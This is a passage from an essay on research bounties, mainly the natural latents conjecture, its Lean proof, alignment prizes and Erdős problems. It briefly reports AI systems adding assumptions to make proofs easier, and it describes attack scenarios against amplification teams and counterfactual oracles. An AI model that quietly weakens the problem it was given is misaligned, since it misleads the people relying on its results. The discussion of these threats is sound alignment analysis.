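They also tried treating a stochastic latent as a random mixture of deterministic ones. KL divergence is convex, so a mixture's redundancy errors are at most the average of its parts' errors. This shows that the stochastic latent is good if the deterministic ones are, but they needed the converse. They used inequalities that limit how much a mixture can gain, but the resulting bound became infinite in some cases. The method also didn't cover the mediation error.

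Harwood and Gillen suggested that an automated theorem prover might solve the problem in the next year or two. It took seven months.

### The Lean proof and its constant

Lorell announced a new proof on 11 August 2026, after about a month of experimenting with ways to use language models to write it. The proof is in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical argument. It shows that a constant C exists such that any X and Y with finitely many values have a deterministic latent D, a function of X and Y, for which

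I(X;Y|D) + H(D|X) + H(D|Y) ≤ C × [I(X;Y|L) + I(L;Y|X) + I(L;X|Y)]

for every latent L. The left side is the total deterministic error of D and the right side is C times the total stochastic error of L. The same C works however many values X and Y have, and the same D works for every L.

Lorell's proof gave C = 1771 for the total error, but the bounty had asked about the largest error. If each of the stochastic latent's errors is at most ε, their total is at most 3ε, so the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with errors of at most 5313ε. The sponsors had hoped for 2ε or 3ε.

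With a constant this large, the theorem is often uninformative. In the earlier example of two batches of 1,000 coin flips, the coin's bias has a total stochastic error of about 1 bit, so the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of no more than 1,771 bits. A latent that never changes has an error of only about 3.9 bits, and the bias rounded to tenths has about 1.6. In general, the theorem's bound is lower than the error of a latent that never changes only if the total stochastic error is less than 1/C of the information that X and Y share. The theorem does show that the ratio cannot grow without limit as X and Y get larger, which numerical searches on small examples could not do.

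Other people soon lowered the constant. One contributor used Fable, an Anthropic model, to reduce it to 698, and the lowest figure announced in the discussion is 96. The contributor hoped to reach single digits before long.

Lorell's tests had suggested that the true value was about 1.838, close to Harwood and Gillen's figure. A contributor then posted a lower bound of about 1.948, which showed that Harwood and Gillen's searches had missed the worst cases. The best possible constant lies between about 1.948 and 96.

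### Checking that Lean had proved the right theorem

Lean can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem's proof is too long and intricate for most people to check, but its statement is short, so a person using a Lean proof only has to check that the formal statement matches the ordinary one. This is much less work than checking the proof, but people can still make mistakes, and a valid proof of the wrong statement can be worse than no proof.

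A commenter on Lorell's announcement raised this worry, and another had seen AI systems add assumptions to make a problem easier. The best reassurance came from someone who had independently written the conjecture in Lean, without AI, before Lorell announced the proof. Lorell's proof also proved this version, with a little extra code to connect the two. The same person also checked the proof with a tool that is harder to trick than Lean's ordinary checks. Someone else read Lorell's main statement and the definitions behind it and thought they were correct.

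A commenter also posted Claude's check of the 698 version. Claude rebuilt the proof from a clean copy, confirmed that the file contained no placeholders for missing steps, and found that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. But it found that 698 was the bound in a separate result, and that the main theorem in the file still had a bound of 1771.

In a later extension, a contributor used GPT 5.6 to prove a version for any number of observables, with a constant that depends on that number. The contributor had looked at the formal statements and was happy with them, but then realised that the proof covered a different redundancy condition from the intended one. With ten observables, any one was supposed to be enough to tell you about the latent, but the proof covered latents for which you might need any nine. The contributor later proved bounds for both conditions and for those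 in between.

Even so, formal checking was more reliable than the alternatives. In 2025, readers congratulated Wentworth and Lorell on the false proof, including one who had read only the introductory summary. In 2026, another researcher spent around two weeks trying to prove the conjecture with Fable. The model produced a purported proof of a similar result with a large constant, so the researcher asked for a Lean version. A week later, after the model had found and fixed flaws dozens of times, the researcher gave up because it wasn't clear how much of the argument was valid.

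### What the sponsors still wanted to understand

Lorell didn't write the argument out in prose, because it was too ugly to show people, and hadn't studied closely how it worked. A reader asked why the problem had been so difficult, and whether mathematicians lacked a theory that would make the proof short or the conjecture was unnatural. Lorell had no idea, but hoped a simpler proof would help answer the question.

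This matters because Wentworth and Lorell wanted more than to know that the theorem was true, and a proof that nobody can explain doesn't add much to human understanding. In *The Plan*, they expect to give some work to AI but to be limited mostly by that understanding, which they need to tell real progress from worthless output.

It also doesn't give a practical way to find the deterministic latent. The sponsors had wanted to compute such latents from data, and Lorell still hoped for a constructive proof, which would show how to build D. A computer can try every function when X and Y are small, but the number of functions grows too quickly for this to work when they are large.

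A commenter on the announcement, apparently Lorell, argued that if the true constant is about 2, a proof that gives 500 probably has little to do with why the theorem holds. Another commenter promised to spend as long as it took to understand the proof once someone reached a small constant.

### A stronger version that fails

One contributor disliked that the theorem adds the three errors together, because a deterministic latent could then reduce one error by increasing another. The contributor wanted D to explain the connection between X and Y at least as well as L does, so that I(X;Y|D) would be no more than I(X;Y|L). The theorem would then only have to bound the redundancy errors.

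A commenter posted a counterexample from Claude. Take the fair bit X and its noisy copy Y from the earlier example, where Y differs from X 11 percent of the time. Let L reveal X on a random 1 percent of occasions and otherwise be blank. The errors, in bits, are:

| Latent | Mediation error | Sum of the redundancy errors |
|---|---|---|
| L, which reveals X 1 percent of the time | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| A constant | 0.500 | 0 |
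| A copy of X | 0 | 0.500 |

The cap on the mediation error is 0.495, which narrowly excludes the constant latent. Every other deterministic latent for these two bits has redundancy errors that add up to at least 0.5, 100 times L's total. If L revealed X only once in 1,000 occasions, the ratio would be 1,000, so no constant factor is large enough.

L's mediation error can be slightly lower than the constant's because L can mix a constant and a copy in any proportion, while a deterministic latent must be one or the other. This problem doesn't affect the original theorem, because L and the constant both have a total error of 0.5.

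A slightly looser cap also avoids the counterexample. If D's mediation error is allowed to be up to twice L's, the constant qualifies whenever L reveals X no more than half the time. When L reveals X more often, a copy of X has less than twice L's redundancy error. The contributor accepted that the strict version was false and began working on a weaker one.

### Who was paid and who has used the theorem

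The sponsors do not appear to have paid anybody for the first conjecture. They had said they might award part of the $500 for a counterexample to it, but Harwood and Gillen's counterexamples were to the resampling lemma. Lorell, one of the sponsors, thanked them for finding the flaw and produced the eventual proof.

The bounty may still deserve some credit for the discovery of the flaw, since Harwood and Gillen had first planned to work on the bounty problem. But they also wanted practice with natural latents proofs, and they checked the proof after the bounty had closed. There was also no prize for the people who later lowered the constant. One of them found the problem a fun challenge and had used many AI tokens on it but relatively little of their own time.

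Work building on the theorem so far seems to consist of better constants, the lower bound and the extension to more observables. Other people have tested and extended it, but nobody appears to have published an application. The contributor who wrote the extension didn't think the result was particularly important to the wider research programme.

The new theorem's clearest use is to support the paper that Wentworth and Lorell rewrote in September 2025. In it, they proved the guarantee for Alice and Bob, and also that any two natural latents for the same observables approximately determine each other. Both results require deterministic latents, and the new theorem shows that one with small errors exists whenever there is a stochastic latent with small enough errors. With C at 96, though, the theorem guarantees a total deterministic error of at most 1 bit only if the total stochastic error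 is at most about a hundredth of a bit.

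## Why theorists offer bounties on their own problems

Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for the natural latents conjecture because they needed it to tidy up a paper. The most straightforward reason to offer a bounty is to remove a bottleneck like this. Such a bounty works only if the published question captures what the sponsor needs and the sponsor still needs the answer when it arrives.

Some sponsors want to reach people who have skills the sponsors lack. The question then has to be understandable to someone who knows nothing about alignment, and that person has to come across it. Other sponsors are looking for colleagues, as Kosoy was with the ALTER prize. *Consider trying the ELK contest* reported that ARC worried that good potential hires were ruling themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed. To recruit this way, a sponsor needs enough entrants to compare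 and a job to offer them.

A sponsor may also pay people to prove them wrong. Critics then need a clear claim to refute, and the sponsor has to be willing to admit when a critic has refuted it.

In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano (2018) invited criticism of his own approach to alignment. In *Contest* (2019), the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong asked for ideas for using a restricted kind of AI system. ARC offered prizes for answers to two mathematical questions in *Prizes for matrix completion problems* (2023). Ruthenis (2025) offered very small sums for objections and useful information in *Research Agenda*. In 2026, ARC announced a much larger contest on estimating what a neural network will do.

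| Sponsor | Asked for | Offered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2018 | Evidence that his approach is doomed | At least $10,000 | $10,000 to three people |
| Armstrong, 2019 | Safe and useful questions for an "oracle" AI | $1,000 | $1,000 among seven people |
| ARC, 2023 | Answers to two questions about matrices | $5,000 each | No full solution; three prizes of $500 |
| Ruthenis, 2025 | Flaws in a research agenda, or information useful to it | $5 to $100 each, from a pool of $500 | No payment announced |
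| ARC, 2026 | A better estimation algorithm | At least $100,000 in total | Second phase closed in October 2026 |

None of these sponsors published a count of entries.

### Two questions about incomplete matrices

ARC's 2023 questions came from trying to estimate properties of a neural network, such as how much its output varies, without running it on huge numbers of inputs. ARC wanted a "heuristic estimator", a procedure that makes a reasonable guess from what has been worked out so far and revises it when someone points out something new.

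Suppose three quantities each have a variance of 1, and the second has a covariance of 0.9 with each of the others. If nobody has calculated the covariance of the first and third, an estimator might guess zero. The variance of first − second + third would then be 3 − 1.8 − 1.8 + 0 = −0.6, but a variance can't be negative. The missing covariance has to be between 0.62 and 1.

A symmetric table of covariances between quantities is positive semidefinite (PSD) if no weighted combination of the quantities has a negative variance. A PSD completion fills the gaps in an incomplete table so that it has this property, but sometimes no completion exists. For example, suppose four quantities each have variance 1. The first and second, the second and third, and the third and fourth all have covariance 0.9, but the first and fourth have covariance −0.9. Each covariance is possible on its own, but the three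 positive ones together require the first and fourth quantities to have a positive covariance too, so no values in the two remaining gaps can make the table PSD.

ARC offered $5,000 for an answer to either of these questions:

- **Completion:** given *m* entries of a table with *n* rows and *n* columns, including the whole diagonal, can an algorithm tell whether a PSD completion exists in time roughly proportional to *n* × *m*?
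- **Approximate squaring:** given a matrix *A* and a choice of *m* entries of *AA*ᵀ, can an algorithm find a PSD matrix that agrees with *AA*ᵀ on those entries in about the same time?

The matrix *AA*ᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of rows of *A*. If a layer of a network multiplies independent inputs of variance 1 by *A*, then *AA*ᵀ is the table of covariances of its outputs. *AA*ᵀ is therefore a completion in the squaring question, so one always exists. The difficulty is finding one quickly. Each entry takes about *n* multiplications, so *m* entries take about *n* × *m*, and ARC wanted to fill in the rest of the table in little more than that. With 10,000 rows and 100,000 chosen entries, *n* × *m* is about a billion steps, while calculating all of *AA*ᵀ by the ordinary method takes about a trillion.

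ARC would also pay for a proof that no such algorithm exists, which could rely on any hardness assumption already in the literature. The algorithm could make small mistakes, accepting a table whose lowest eigenvalue (roughly, the lowest variance of any combination of standard size) was at least −ε. But its running time could grow only as a power of log(1/ε), so tightening ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 should take only a few times as much work. If the time grew in proportion to 1/ε, it would take 100 times as much.

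### What the entries settled

Nobody solved either problem. In the comments on *Prizes for matrix completion problems*, someone said the completion question was very likely NP-hard, then withdrew the claim after rechecking the proof. Another person spent a couple of hours on approximate squaring and found a quick method that got all the chosen covariances right but made the variances too large. This avoids the hard part, because any table becomes PSD if you make the diagonal large enough.

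Som Bagchi and Jacob Stavrianos won $500 for an argument that the logarithmic requirement was the obstacle. If you fill the gaps with zeros, you get a table that is mostly zeros and need to find its lowest eigenvalue. You can repeatedly multiply the table by a vector. Each multiplication takes little computation because of the zeros, but the number of repetitions grows too quickly as ε shrinks. Repeatedly squaring the table takes far fewer steps, but the zeros soon disappear and every step becomes a full matrix multiplication. Bagchi and Stavrianos said that this suggested the problem was hard but did not prove it.

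According to ARC's *Matrix completion prize results*, the other two $500 prizes went to Elad Hazan, who had solved a related problem and pointed ARC to the paper, and Shalev Ben-David, who reduced the problem to computing a known quantity called the gamma-2 norm. Both are university computer scientists, so the offer reached people outside alignment. ARC had also asked about the problem on MathOverflow, a website for research mathematicians, without using any alignment vocabulary.

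ARC concluded that the problems were hard and that it probably wasn't overlooking a simple solution. The evidence for this is weak, since ARC didn't say how many capable people had tried or for how long. ARC guessed that an algorithm with polynomial dependence on 1/ε was possible but would be challenging to find. *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems* (Angell, 2024) presented such solutions in January 2024, after the prize had closed, but they don't settle the logarithmic version.

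By then, ARC had relaxed its requirements. It had hoped for an estimator that would never imply a negative variance for any combination of outputs. Eric Neyman, who worked with ARC, proved that a more general form of this requirement was incompatible with the other properties ARC wanted in a fast estimator, unless two complexity classes that most experts believe to be different are the same. ARC decided to require only that the estimator revise its estimates when someone raises a particular combination. In the example with three quantities, it could estimate the missing covariance as zero, then revise that estimate when someone points out that the variance of first − second + third can't be negative.

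So the prize helped ARC abandon a requirement. Its announcement had allowed for this by offering smaller sums for anything that helped ARC realise it should give up. But the questions had stopped being a bottleneck before anyone answered even the weaker version.

### Paying for objections

Christiano's approach, iterated amplification, starts with a person who answers hard questions by splitting them into parts and giving the parts to AI assistants. Engineers train a new assistant to imitate the whole team, give the person copies of that assistant, and repeat. Many people favoured this approach or something like it, so Christiano wanted to hear about any fatal flaw as early as possible. He already knew of plenty of possible problems and wanted an argument that the natural ways of fixing one of them would all fail.

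Christiano hoped that a team would be hard to manipulate if each member saw only a small piece of the input. In a reply that won $3,000, Eric Langlois argued that a team able to answer general questions could probably also run any computer program, since systems often acquire this ability by accident. A malicious input could then act as a program and control the team's answer without corrupting any single member. Langlois credited William Saunders with the further point that members who see very little may also find it harder to notice the attack.

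Wei Dai received $5,000 for a post and discussion about the difficulty of learning corrigibility in small pieces, and Saunders received $2,000 for clearly explaining a constraint on the design. Christiano said the process had clarified his thinking. He described the winning points as reasons to expect more difficulty, but didn't say that any of them ruled out the approach. He had promised the money to his favourite contributions, so he could pay it without agreeing that he was wrong.

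Armstrong paid for some refutations even though he hadn't asked for any. His contest was about oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. One type, the counterfactual oracle, earns its reward only when nobody sees its answer, so it has no reason to use the answer to manipulate people. The other type must choose from a short list of answers, which limits the harm it can do. Armstrong offered $350 for the best question to ask each type and $300 for other interesting ideas.

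Vladimir Slepnev suggested asking a counterfactual oracle to predict the most useful message that people would send back to themselves from a week in the future. He warned that if nobody sees the answer and a hostile AI arises during that week, that AI might write the message. If people use several oracles whose periods of prediction overlap, such messages could pass backwards from one oracle to the next over decades. In the discussion that followed, someone proposed that whenever an oracle's answer is hidden, people should stop using oracles until the period it was predicting has passed.

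Armstrong (2020) reported in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* that Slepnev got $150 for finding this flaw and Christiano got $50 for criticising someone else's entry. Two thirds of the $300 went to criticism. In a comment on *Under a week left to win $1,000! By questioning Oracle AIs*, Wei Dai had proposed that future contests reserve some of the money for comments that find flaws in entries.

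The contest did less to reach new people. Wei Dai and Saunders, who had both won money from Christiano the year before, took the two main prizes, sharing one of them. Slepnev had helped run the AI Alignment Prize, which Christiano had funded.

Ruthenis, who had won $11,000 from AI Alignment Awards, offered prizes of $5 to $100 for criticism of an agenda that aims to build a model of the world people can read and use without having to build an agent around it. Ruthenis warned that most objections would earn nothing because they would repeat known problems, and suggested that critics start with a list of one-sentence objections, then expand only those that seemed new. This sensibly keeps the work in proportion to the prize.

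*Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* asked for help with a narrower question, which was how to represent information that belongs to a group of variables but to none of them alone. For example, if you toss two fair coins, neither coin tells you whether the two match. Ruthenis wanted to give such information its own variable, but the two tosses contain only 2 bits, and a third variable for the match makes the description 3 bits long. This is awkward for a method meant to find the shortest description. One reader suggested defining shared information over groups of variables, and Ruthenis thought this definition felt more correct. The reader also pointed to a recent impossibility result about splitting information into parts. Ruthenis thanked the reader but did not mention a payment. Ruthenis was still advertising the bounties in March 2026.

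### Bounties, salaries and co-authorship

A researcher paid $60,000 a year, the bottom of ALTER's advertised range, earns $5,000 a month. For the money alone, someone with a 10 percent chance of solving one of ARC's problems could justify working on it for about three days. Ruthenis could live on $40,000 a year, so the $500 pool would have covered less than five days of living expenses. Wentworth and Lorell spent most of four months on their own $500 conjecture.

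A bounty this small can persuade someone who already has most of the answer to send it in, as Hazan did with an existing paper, but it can't pay for the research itself. Its main advantage over hiring is that the sponsor doesn't have to know who that person is. People may also work on a problem because they enjoy it, but for them a clear statement of the problem probably matters more than the money.

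A salary or grant pays for failed attempts too, so a sponsor who wants months of work on an uncertain problem will usually need to offer one. The sponsor can also redirect an employee when the question changes. While ARC's prize offer was still open, ARC told readers that it didn't expect new submissions to win and wouldn't recommend starting work. It didn't have to pay anyone for the weeks they had already spent on the problem.

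Co-authorship costs the sponsor little money and may be worth more than $5,000 to an academic. ARC promised to invite winners as co-authors if their result became a significant part of a paper, and otherwise left them free to publish alone. But a co-author normally expects regular discussion, and sponsors were trying to save time. Christiano warned that he probably couldn't engage much with most objections, and ARC said it might apply a higher standard if it received more than five incorrect proposals. Armstrong took more than nine months to award his $1,000 prize.

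ARC's 2026 contest avoids some of this work by scoring entries automatically. Contestants write an algorithm that receives the weights of a random neural network and estimates its average output over random inputs, within a fixed computing budget. The obvious method is to run the network on many inputs and average the results, but ARC expects the best algorithms to work from the weights instead. It encourages contestants to use language models, partly to find out how much of its research the models can do. Somebody still has to read technical reports to award a separate prize for the best algorithmic idea. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the organisers tightened the rules on what submitted code could do and cut each team's daily limit from 50 submissions to 10.

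### Who checks that the problem matters

In most of these cases, the same person or organisation chose the problem, put up the money and judged the answers. A correct answer can therefore win even if nobody else has asked whether the problem was worth solving. Theorists know best what is holding up their own work, but they can be wrong about it. When ARC announced its 2026 contest, it described its earlier prizes as either more pedagogical or "less central to our agenda".

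In 2023, a computer scientist outside ARC could judge whether an algorithm for PSD completions was correct and how surprising it would be. Outsiders would have struggled to judge whether ARC needed one, because that required knowledge of its unfinished theory of estimators. ARC itself thought most readers should wait for a fuller account before engaging with the theory.

Outsiders can refute a sponsor's conjecture, as a commenter did by finding a counterexample to Wentworth and Lorell's second natural latents conjecture within the terms of the bounty. But a counterexample can't show that a true conjecture is useless. That takes an argument that the research programme is mistaken, and the sponsor decides whether the argument succeeds. Christiano did not promise that his decisions would be defensible, and Ruthenis pays only for objections that change Ruthenis's mind.

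Publishing objections lets other researchers and funders read them, whether or not the sponsor pays. In a comment on Ruthenis's agenda, a researcher who had worked on program induction, the automatic discovery of programs that explain data, wrote that the plan seemed to need a nearly complete solution to that field's central problem. The researcher asked what advantage Ruthenis had over people who had worked on it for decades. Ruthenis welcomed the question but answered privately, to avoid publishing ideas that might also make AI more capable, and invited the critic to tell other readers how convincing the answer was. The critic does not appear to have done so.

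## Erdős's cash prizes for open mathematical problems

Mathematicians offered small bounties long before alignment researchers did. The best-known offers came from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. He wrote over 1,500 papers and travelled from one university to the next, staying with other mathematicians. He posed problems wherever he went, and for hundreds of them he promised money to the first person to find a solution.

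### How Erdős set the sums and who pays them

Erdős set each sum according to how hard or important he thought the problem was. In Quanta Magazine's *Cash for Math* (2017), his friend Ronald Graham, also a mathematician, described how Erdős would think about a problem for a while, fail to see how to solve it, and say, "Maybe it's a $25 problem or possibly a $100 problem." His largest offers were for thousands of dollars. In one paper about points in the plane, he offered $100 for settling one conjecture and $500 for another, which he called "no doubt very difficult". He was continuing a custom from the cafés of early 20th-century Poland, where mathematicians offered a bottle of wine or a good meal for solving a new problem.

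Erdős paid the prizes with his own money, though he lived on small lecture fees. Graham managed his money and, after Erdős died, paid winners from a small fund Erdős had left. The prizes now come from the Combinatorics Foundation, a small non-profit founded in 2015, and the mathematician Steve Butler administers them.

Under the terms on the Combinatorics Foundation's *Erdős Problems* page, Erdős must have offered the prize in one of his own publications, so an anecdote from a lecture isn't enough. The solution must have appeared in a reputable peer-reviewed journal, and no earlier solution may have appeared in a comparable publication. The foundation has no legal duty to pay and can award all, part or none of the sum.

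Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, began collecting Erdős's problems in an online database in 2023. The database shows the highest sum Erdős is recorded as offering for each problem, but Bloom is not involved in paying the prizes. Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era* reports that the database contained 1,221 problems on 17 October 2026, with 576 listed as resolved and 645 as open.

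Winners have claimed only a small share of the prizes. In 1998, Graham and the mathematician Fan Chung published a book of about 200 of Erdős's problems in graph theory, some with cash prizes. By 2017, they had needed to pay prizes for three of the problems.

### Prizes paid and a prize refused

Erdős paid his first large sum, $1,000, to Endre Szemerédi in 1974. Szemerédi had proved that any set containing a fixed share of the whole numbers, however small, must contain evenly spaced runs of every length. The numbers 5, 11, 17, 23 are a run of four. According to Graham, Szemerédi took on the problem because he "could certainly use the money".

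Szemerédi's proof led to a great deal of other mathematics. It used an early form of his regularity lemma, a standard tool that divides any large network into a limited number of parts whose connections look mostly random. In 2004, Ben Green and Terence Tao used Szemerédi's theorem to show that the prime numbers also contain evenly spaced runs of every length, even though primes become rarer among larger numbers. Szemerédi later won the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics, mainly for work that came out of this proof.

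The $10,000 prize was for a problem about large gaps between consecutive primes. In 1938, Robert Rankin had proved that some gaps are larger than a constant times a formula that grows slightly faster than the average gap. Erdős wanted a proof that this holds for any constant, however large. In 2014, James Maynard proved it, as did Green, Tao, Kevin Ford and Sergei Konyagin, working independently of him. The five shared the prize. Graham put in $5,000 himself, and recalled that the $10,000 offer had seemed a bit rash even when Erdős first made it. Four of the five later proved a related result with Carl Pomerance, that there are unusually long runs of consecutive *n* for which a formula such as *n*² + 1 never gives a prime.

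Erdős sometimes paid for partial solutions. He gave Jeff Kahn a $100 "consolation prize" for nearly proving a conjecture about the number of colours needed for a certain kind of network. Kahn's bound exceeded the conjectured number by a percentage that shrinks towards zero as the network grows. Five other mathematicians later proved the conjecture for all large enough networks.

Graham was stricter than Erdős. Erdős had offered $500 for the "happy ending" problem, which asks how many points you need to scatter on a plane before some of them must form a convex polygon with a given number of corners. When someone came very close to the conjectured answer, Graham admired the result and wanted to reward it somehow, but he decided not to award a prize because "it's hard to know where to draw the line". He was carrying out a dead friend's promises and needed a rule he could apply to everyone, so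 he had less freedom to be generous than Erdős had with his own money and problems.

### What the money did

Szemerédi's case is the clearest example of somebody working on an Erdős problem for the money, but it may not be typical. *Prizes and open problems*, a page on a Bar-Ilan University website that lists similar offers, points out that there is no proof that Erdős's money led to the solution of any problem. The offers amused his audiences, and the page suggests they could also stimulate research by drawing attention to particular questions.

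Most mathematicians seem to treat the size of a prize as information about the problem. Bloom calls the sums a reasonable guide to how interesting or difficult Erdős thought a problem was, but warns that he wasn't always consistent. The sums are only a rough guide. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a set of 68 conjectures that Bloom chose as the most interesting and difficult of those still open. Many have large prizes, but many others have none, and Bloom left out some problems with large prizes.

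A prize can also confer status. In 2026, Bloom wrote that an AI system had "solved a $500 Erdős problem", using the sum to show how highly Erdős had regarded the problem. Other mathematicians would understand the phrase the same way whether or not anyone collected the $500. A new sponsor who offers $500 can't expect this effect, because people can interpret Erdős's figure only by comparing it with his other offers and what people later learned about those problems.

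### Forgotten answers and loosely worded problems

Bloom added a comments section to the database in August 2025, and a community of professionals and hobbyists soon formed around it. At first, AI helped mostly by finding existing solutions. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke used ChatGPT to find published solutions to 10 problems that the database listed as open. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* describes the backlash in October 2025, when some OpenAI researchers promoted GPT-5's results as mathematical breakthroughs. Over the following months, AI tools helped get about 100 problems marked as solved, and Scientific American reported that most of this help was literature search.

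People were sometimes wrong to think their solutions were new. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted an AI-generated proof for Problem 333 and said that he and his collaborator, Liam Price, knew of no earlier human solution. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. By 4 January, the pair had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier solution.

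A different difficulty with Problem 728 was deciding what Erdős had meant. Tao described the AI solution as being in the spirit of the problem, "as reconstructed by the Erdos problem website community". Erdős stated some problems ambiguously, and Bloom has reworded many of them, occasionally having to choose the most sensible version. Otherwise, a solver may correctly answer a question Erdős didn't mean to ask. The database marked 11 problems as ambiguous in October 2026, though people often notice an ambiguity only when someone submits an unexpected solution.

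In January 2026, a Google DeepMind team reported on a search of 700 problems listed as open. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, the team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more, so about two thirds of the 13 answers were already in print.

In May, another DeepMind team reported that its AI agent had settled nine of 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine statements came from seven problems, and that the agent had unambiguously resolved only four. For two others it had settled some parts or a variant, but the original problems remain open. The answer to the seventh, Problem 741, depends on how "density", the share of whole numbers that belong to a set, is defined. As you count higher, this share may approach a single value or keep rising and falling. The agent disproved the claim for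 sets whose share approaches a single value, and proved it for the highest level that the share keeps returning to. The version using the lowest level is still open.

The nine formal statements were precise and the proofs were valid, but there was doubt about how much of each original problem they covered. Rediscovery is probably less common for famous problems, because the experts who have worked on them know the literature well.

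### The unit distance conjecture

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly 1 unit apart.

A square grid of *n* points with a spacing of 1 has nearly 2*n* pairs at distance 1, since most points have four neighbours at that distance. Shrinking the spacing to one fifth gives more pairs. Points are then 1 unit apart if they are 5 steps apart along a row or column, or 3 steps in one direction and 4 in the other. Most points in a large grid now have 12 neighbours at distance 1, which gives about 6*n* pairs. Larger grids allow distances that occur in even more directions, so the number of pairs per point keeps growing, but very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. More precisely, he conjectured that for any fixed ε above zero, the maximum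 number of pairs grows more slowly than *n*<sup>1+ε</sup>.

The model found arrangements that do keep up for some fixed ε. Each grid point corresponds to a pair of whole numbers. The model instead used number systems in which each number has many whole-number coordinates, then projected them onto the plane. The extra coordinates allow many more steps of length exactly 1. Alon, Bloom and colleagues checked and simplified the proof in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, and their version gives an ε of about 6 × 10<sup>−38</sup>. This is tiny, but the conjecture ruled out every positive value. People have since improved the construction, although *Erdős unit distance exponent* reports that this kind of method can't raise the exponent above about 1.243. The best proven upper limit for all arrangements is 4/3.

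Erdős offered $300 for the problem in 1982 and had raised this to $500 by 1995, when he made clear that either a proof or a disproof would qualify. Nobody appears to have announced a payment. Before paying, the Combinatorics Foundation would require publication in a peer-reviewed journal, and its terms include nothing about AI. It would also have to decide whom to pay, since the original paper's only listed author is "OpenAI".

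The $500 prize had done little to encourage people to look for a counterexample. Erdős consistently said he believed the conjecture, and Bloom thinks most people therefore tried to prove it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who had thought about the problem a little, wrote that it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. Bloom also pointed out that a human solver would have needed to think the old grid construction was worth generalising, and to know enough about an area of number theory that few geometers study.

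The disproof has already led four mathematicians, including Bloom, to disprove a version of the sum-product conjecture using related techniques. The conjecture is that if you take a set of numbers and form all the sums and all the products of two members, at least one of these new sets must be much larger than the original. Their counterexample uses real numbers, and the conjecture for whole numbers remains open. But Bloom thought the disproof of the unit distance conjecture would disappoint some geometers, because a proof would probably have required powerful new geometric tools, which the disproof did not supply.

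### What later AI solutions cost

AI systems have since solved more of the hard problems. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved five of Bloom's 68 conjectures, with proofs in Lean. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, about as much as many of Erdős's prizes. A $500 prize could pay for a typical successful attempt, but not for all the failed ones, because Epoch AI spent more than $220,000 on all its attempts with the model, or about $44,000 for each conjecture solved.

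In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems from many areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems and that each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. About 42 percent of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of Bloom's 68 conjectures, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) attributes many of these solutions to the release.

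This has changed who wants to work on the problems. Noga Alon, who estimates he has solved a few dozen, told Quanta Magazine he had stopped trying because there was no longer any point. Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer service company and nearly completed a master's degree in mathematics, still enjoys simplifying and generalising the proofs AI models produce. Neither mentioned prize money.

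### What alignment bounties lack

People had good reason to trust Erdős's choice of problems. *Paul Erdős and his problems* (University of Florida, 1999), an abstract for a lecture by Graham, describes Erdős's instinct for problems that were "attackable" and "enabling", meaning that a solution would lead to a significant advance. Mathematicians could check this against decades of results, and anyone who solved one of his problems could expect others to care. Alignment sponsors have no comparable record yet, so a solver has to trust their judgment that an answer would be useful.

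Trust can also mislead people, as it did with the unit distance conjecture. A sponsor who wants serious work on both sides of a question might do better not to say which answer they expect.

Erdős's problems also lasted. The unit distance problem was as interesting in 2026 as it had been in 1946, and someone could work on it for ten years without worrying that Erdős would stop needing the answer. Alignment sponsors usually want a result for work already under way and may stop needing it, as ARC did with its matrix questions. Most of Erdős's problems are also short enough to state in a sentence or two. Alignment questions can be short and precise too, like the natural latents conjecture, but it's much harder to write such a question about how to stop a trained system from pursuing the wrong goal.

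The audiences differ even more. Alon believed that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the unit distance problem, along with many from other fields. They already had the training and salaries to work on it. The ALTER prize offered 100 times as much money and received one submission, partly because almost nobody knew the theory. The natural latents conjecture needed much less background, but most people who knew enough information theory to attempt it had probably never heard of it.

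Erdős's successors also have help with judging. The Combinatorics Foundation waits for a journal's referees and other mathematicians to accept a solution, so it doesn't need to check the proof itself. Alignment sponsors usually judge the answers themselves, and a blog post may get no careful reader for weeks. A computer can do much of the checking when the question is purely mathematical, as it did for the later natural latents proof, but nobody can check a proposed training method that way.

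A small new field can copy the precise statements and checkable proofs of Erdős's problems if it limits its bounties to mathematics, but this excludes many of the questions its researchers most want answered. It can't quickly acquire a trusted problem-setter or a large trained audience. AI models may partly make up for the missing audience, since they can attempt problems that few people have studied. They have already solved Erdős problems that mathematicians had forgotten. But many of those problems proved to be of little interest, even though mathematicians trusted Erdős's judgement.

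## What economics shows about small cash prizes

Economists have measured the effects of prizes in several fields outside mathematics, and they have a standard model of how much work a prize should attract. Nobody has shown that the prize money Erdős offered led to a solution.

### How much work a prize should attract

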